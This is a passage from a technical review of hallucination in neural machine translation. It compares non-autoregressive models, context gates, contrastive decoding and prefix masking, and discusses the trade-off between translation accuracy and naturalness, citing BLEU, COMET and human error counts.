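It is less clear that the gate helped by shifting weight to the source. Tu and colleagues say that translations with a higher source weight improved more, but their reported correlations are close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.17. Adjusting the balance for each word probably mattered more than the average balance.

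The prefix can also help a model use its source. *Learning to Refine Source Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses the decoder's current state to determine how much of each source vector to pass on before predicting the next word. In Chinese-to-English translation, this raised BLEU from 36.01 to 37.03. Adding a second encoder to reprocess the filtered source raised it to 38.35, whereas an ordinary extra encoder layer reached only 36.30. Information about what has already been translated can help a model find what is still missing, so a method that weakens reliance on the prefix may also weaken this ability.

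### Translation without a prefix

*Non-autoregressive* models write all the words of a translation at the same time, so they have no prefix at all. Researchers developed them for speed, but they also show what happens when reliance on the prefix falls to zero. In the version that Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, introduced, the probability of a translation is

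$$P(y \mid x) = p(T \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x)$$

The model first predicts the length $T$, then predicts each word from the source alone. Gu and colleagues compare this to a panel of translators who each choose one word without knowing what the others chose.

Their example is "Thank you", which can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. Suppose each makes up half of the training examples. An ordinary model that has written "Vielen" will continue with "Dank". A non-autoregressive model gives "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "schön" and "Dank" 0.5 each in the second. If it draws the two words independently, half of its translations will be "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön".

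Repetition has the same cause. If a word comes fourth in one good translation and fifth in another, the model may write it in both places. Gu and colleagues' model translated "wheelchairs bought and sold like used cars" with a phrase that begins "Stühle Stühle" ("chairs chairs") and uses the word for "sold" twice.

The gap in quality was large at first. Across four translation directions, the basic model scored 3.9 to 6.4 BLEU below an ordinary one, though it was about 15 times faster. The best version narrowed the gap to between 0.3 and 4.3 points, but it produced 100 candidates and used an ordinary model, which relies on the prefix, to choose among them.

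In *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared newer non-autoregressive designs with an ordinary model on German-to-English translation. Three professional translators also marked errors in 100 translations from each system. The table gives weighted error totals, in which a major error usually counts five points and a minor one counts one.

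| | BLEU | COMET | Fluency errors | Accuracy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 32.04 | 84.72 | 34 | 142 |
| Basic design | 27.55 | 75.50 | not judged | not judged |
| MgMO | 30.32 | 81.15 | 52 | 240 |
| CTC | 30.52 | 80.06 | 63 | 281 |
| DAT | 32.26 | 83.32 | 38 | 184 |

MgMO trains on scores for whole translations. CTC lets the model leave positions blank and merges repeated words. DAT, the best of the three, produces several times as many candidate words as it needs and picks a path through them. It chooses each word partly according to the one before, which brings back a little of the reliance on the prefix.

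DAT matches the ordinary model on BLEU, but not on COMET or in the translators' judgement. Its one-word memory is too short to keep track of what it has already generated. For example, one of its translations begins "By the beginning of November", mentions seven races, and then adds "until the beginning of November". Li and colleagues found similar repetition in an ordinary model after cutting its decoder from six layers to one. To avoid such repetition, a model therefore has to process its prefix thoroughly as well as have access to it.

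Even these scores understate the importance of the prefix. All the models in the table trained on translations written by an ordinary model, which tends to translate the same phrase the same way and has already made the choices that require a prefix. When Li and colleagues trained on human translations instead, the ordinary model scored almost the same (31.89), but the basic non-autoregressive design fell from 27.55 to 16.85.

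Among the models without a prefix, CTC had nearly twice as many accuracy error points as the ordinary model, and MgMO had 69 per cent more. In both, accuracy suffered proportionally more than fluency. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reliance on the prefix were the main cause of unfaithful output, although the study did not count hallucinations.

The translators also recorded more *additions*, meaning content that the source does not support or that repeats earlier content. They found about 2 in the ordinary model's 100 translations, 5 in MgMO's, 13 in CTC's and 15 in DAT's. Most of these were probably not hallucinations in the usual sense, because DAT's were mainly repeated phrases and the translators counted many of CTC's misspelled words as irrelevant content.

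One result does favour the models with no prefix. When Li and colleagues deleted, blanked out or swapped some of the source words, MgMO and CTC lost a smaller share of their COMET scores than the ordinary model did. Li and colleagues suggest this is because an early mistake cannot spread when no later word depends on it. On unfamiliar kinds of text, however, CTC's scores dropped sharply, while those of the ordinary model and DAT fell less. Translation models hallucinate most on such text, so a benefit would matter most there.

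Some of the non-autoregressive models' errors may also come from the model that generated their training data. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* found that model-generated training data can amplify hallucinations.

### How much correction is too much?

Removing the prefix entirely is far more drastic than any of the remedies. To find the best compromise between translation quality and reduced hallucination, researchers would have to strengthen a correction step by step and measure both each time, which hardly anyone has done.

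Zhang and colleagues tested several settings with Llama 2 and found that moderate ones worked best. In contrastive decoding, a penalty weight of 0.1 was too low to help much, and a weight of 1 made the translations ungrammatical. Masking 5 or 15 per cent of the prefix in training gave strong results, but training broke down at higher rates. They judged these settings by BLEU or COMET alone, so their results don't show whether faithfulness peaked at the same settings or kept rising after quality began to fall.

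Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues altered 10 to 90 per cent of the target words, in steps of ten. They report results only for the settings that gave the highest BLEU on a separate set of sentences, so their study does not show how altering more of the words affected translation quality.

One reason for a sudden decline is that grammar often depends on several neighbouring words at once. If training masks each token independently with a probability of 15 per cent, the last three tokens all remain visible 61 per cent of the time. If the probability rises to 50 per cent, they all remain visible only 12.5 per cent of the time, about a fifth as often.

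Waldendorf and colleagues came closest to measuring both effects in their contrastive experiments, because they scored hallucinated sentences separately from the rest. When they made their correction strong only where the model was unsure of the next word, they kept 63 per cent of the gain on hallucinated sentences and 8 per cent of the loss on the others.

The adjustable version therefore raises the average score even if only about one sentence in 35 is a hallucination, rather than one in five. This also fits the reasoning behind context gates, since the words a model can safely predict from its prefix are often those to which it assigns the highest probability.

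### Why quality and hallucination scores can diverge

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in tasks such as summarising, and hard to observe in clean text. They therefore have little effect on average scores. Suppose a hallucinated sentence scores 54 on COMET, an accurate one scores 81, and one sentence in a hundred is a hallucination. Fixing every hallucination would raise the average by 0.27 points. If the fix also made the other 99 sentences slightly clumsier, a loss of 0.3 points on each would cancel the gain. If one sentence in three were a hallucination, fixing them all would raise the average by nine points.

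Wang and Sennrich's minimum risk training helped on unfamiliar text but left BLEU almost unchanged on medical text, where hallucinations were rare.

The scores can also diverge on sentences full of hallucinations, so rarity does not fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues scored the 100 difficult sentences that their annotators had judged.

| | Hallucinations | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, no tuning | 26 | 11.7 | 69.2 |
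| Ordinary tuning | 21 | 14.8 | 74.7 |
| Tuning with a masked prefix | 9 | 15.4 | 75.0 |

Between the first two rows, hallucinations fall by 5 and BLEU rises by 3.1. Between the last two, hallucinations fall by 12 but BLEU rises by just 0.6. Ordinary tuning probably teaches the model the vocabulary and style of human translations, which BLEU rewards in every sentence. When a hallucination is corrected, the new translation may still use different words from the reference, so BLEU may rise little.

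A cautious translation can even get a lower BLEU score than a fluent but invented one, despite being more faithful. When a model is uncertain about a German sentence, it may produce a stiff, word-for-word translation that shares few phrases with the reference. A fluent, invented translation may share several common phrases with the reference by chance, such as "do not" or "in the".

### Accuracy against naturalness

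Researchers have recently asked whether any system could avoid such a trade-off. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, prove that, under their definitions, accuracy and naturalness must eventually conflict. A system's *accuracy* is its average score when a metric compares its translations with the source, a reference or both. Its *naturalness* depends on how closely its output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. They then define the best accuracy that any system can reach at a given level of naturalness:

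$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\ \text{accuracy}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{naturalness}(Q) \ge N$$

Here $Q$ is any possible translation system. Requiring more naturalness can only rule out systems, so $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ rises. For common measures of naturalness, the curve also bends downwards, so each further equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but doesn't show that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" does but sounds odd. A system that ignored its source and printed random sentences of good English would produce natural text that was useless as translation. A translation model that relied only on its prefix would come close to this.

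The theorem applies to the best possible systems. A system that falls well short of the curve can become more accurate and more natural at the same time, as Tu and colleagues' system did with a context gate. A system has to trade one for the other only when it is near the curve. Flamich and colleagues use this to explain why training a system on an accuracy score improves naturalness at first and can then damage it.

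The proof is limited by its assumption that natural English is the same whatever language a text was translated from, and it does not establish how steep the trade-off is. The trade-off is expected to be mild between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan and stronger between German and Japanese. The proof also does not cover how a system uses its prefix, so it cannot show that a particular remedy has reached the point where greater faithfulness must reduce fluency.

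The metrics may understate the loss in quality. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular translation metrics favour accuracy over fluency. The tests that researchers use to choose between metrics have the same bias, because of the mix of translation systems they include. If COMET shares this bias, weaker reliance on the prefix could make translations noticeably clumsier while lowering COMET scores only slightly. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) proposes weighting the systems in such tests differently, so that researchers can choose the balance between accuracy and fluency. It also cites a 2018 finding that fluency affects how much people trust a translation, independently of its accuracy. Clumsiness can therefore make readers trust an accurate translation less, but it may also warn them when something is wrong.

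### The remedies compared

The table shows the change in hallucination and in translation quality for each remedy with reported results for both. The studies define hallucination differently and used different models and texts, so the table does not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Study | Hallucination | Quality | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | Zhong and colleagues | 22.6% to 21.6% of words | BLEU +0.6 | Simultaneous translation, wait-3, German to English |
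| Unfluent targets | Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues | Fewer very low-scoring outputs | BLEU +1.6 on familiar text, +1.8 to +10.2 on unfamiliar text | Small training sets |
| Masked prefix in tuning | Zhang and colleagues | 21 to 9 of 100 | BLEU +0.6 on the same sentences, +0.3 to +1.6 on general tests | Llama 2, compared with ordinary tuning |
| Minimum risk training | Wang and Sennrich | 33% to 26% on unfamiliar text | BLEU +0.8 on unfamiliar text, −0.1 on familiar text | German to English, medical training data |
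| Contrast with a random source | Sennrich and colleagues | 7.3% to 2.4% of outputs | chrF2 +1.3 overall, −0.5 for English with German and French | 57 directions, mostly with little training data |
| Contrast with weakened attention | Waldendorf and colleagues | 932 to 329 detected | COMET +11.0 on hallucinated sentences, −2.6 on others | 19 directions, multilingual model |
| Contrast with no source | Zhang and colleagues | 64 to 26 of 100 | BLEU +1.2 on selected sentences, about 0 on general tests | Llama 2 without tuning |
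| More attention to the source | Zhang and colleagues | 64 to 25 of 100 | BLEU +2.1 on selected sentences, +0.3 on general tests | Llama 2 without tuning |

Both measures improve where the original model often failed: on unfamiliar text, in languages with little training data, and on sentences selected for their poor translations. The trade-offs are clearest where the model already translated well. Contrastive decoding lowered quality between English and German or French, and on sentences whose original translations were not hallucinations. Masking the prefix during tuning is the main exception. It also raised BLEU on general tests, though Zhang and colleagues did not count hallucinations there.

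In two of the rows, hallucination counts and quality scores seem to agree more than they really do. Sánchez-Cartagena et al. and Sennrich et al. counted translations as hallucinations when they had low overlap with a reference, and their quality scores also measure overlap with a reference.
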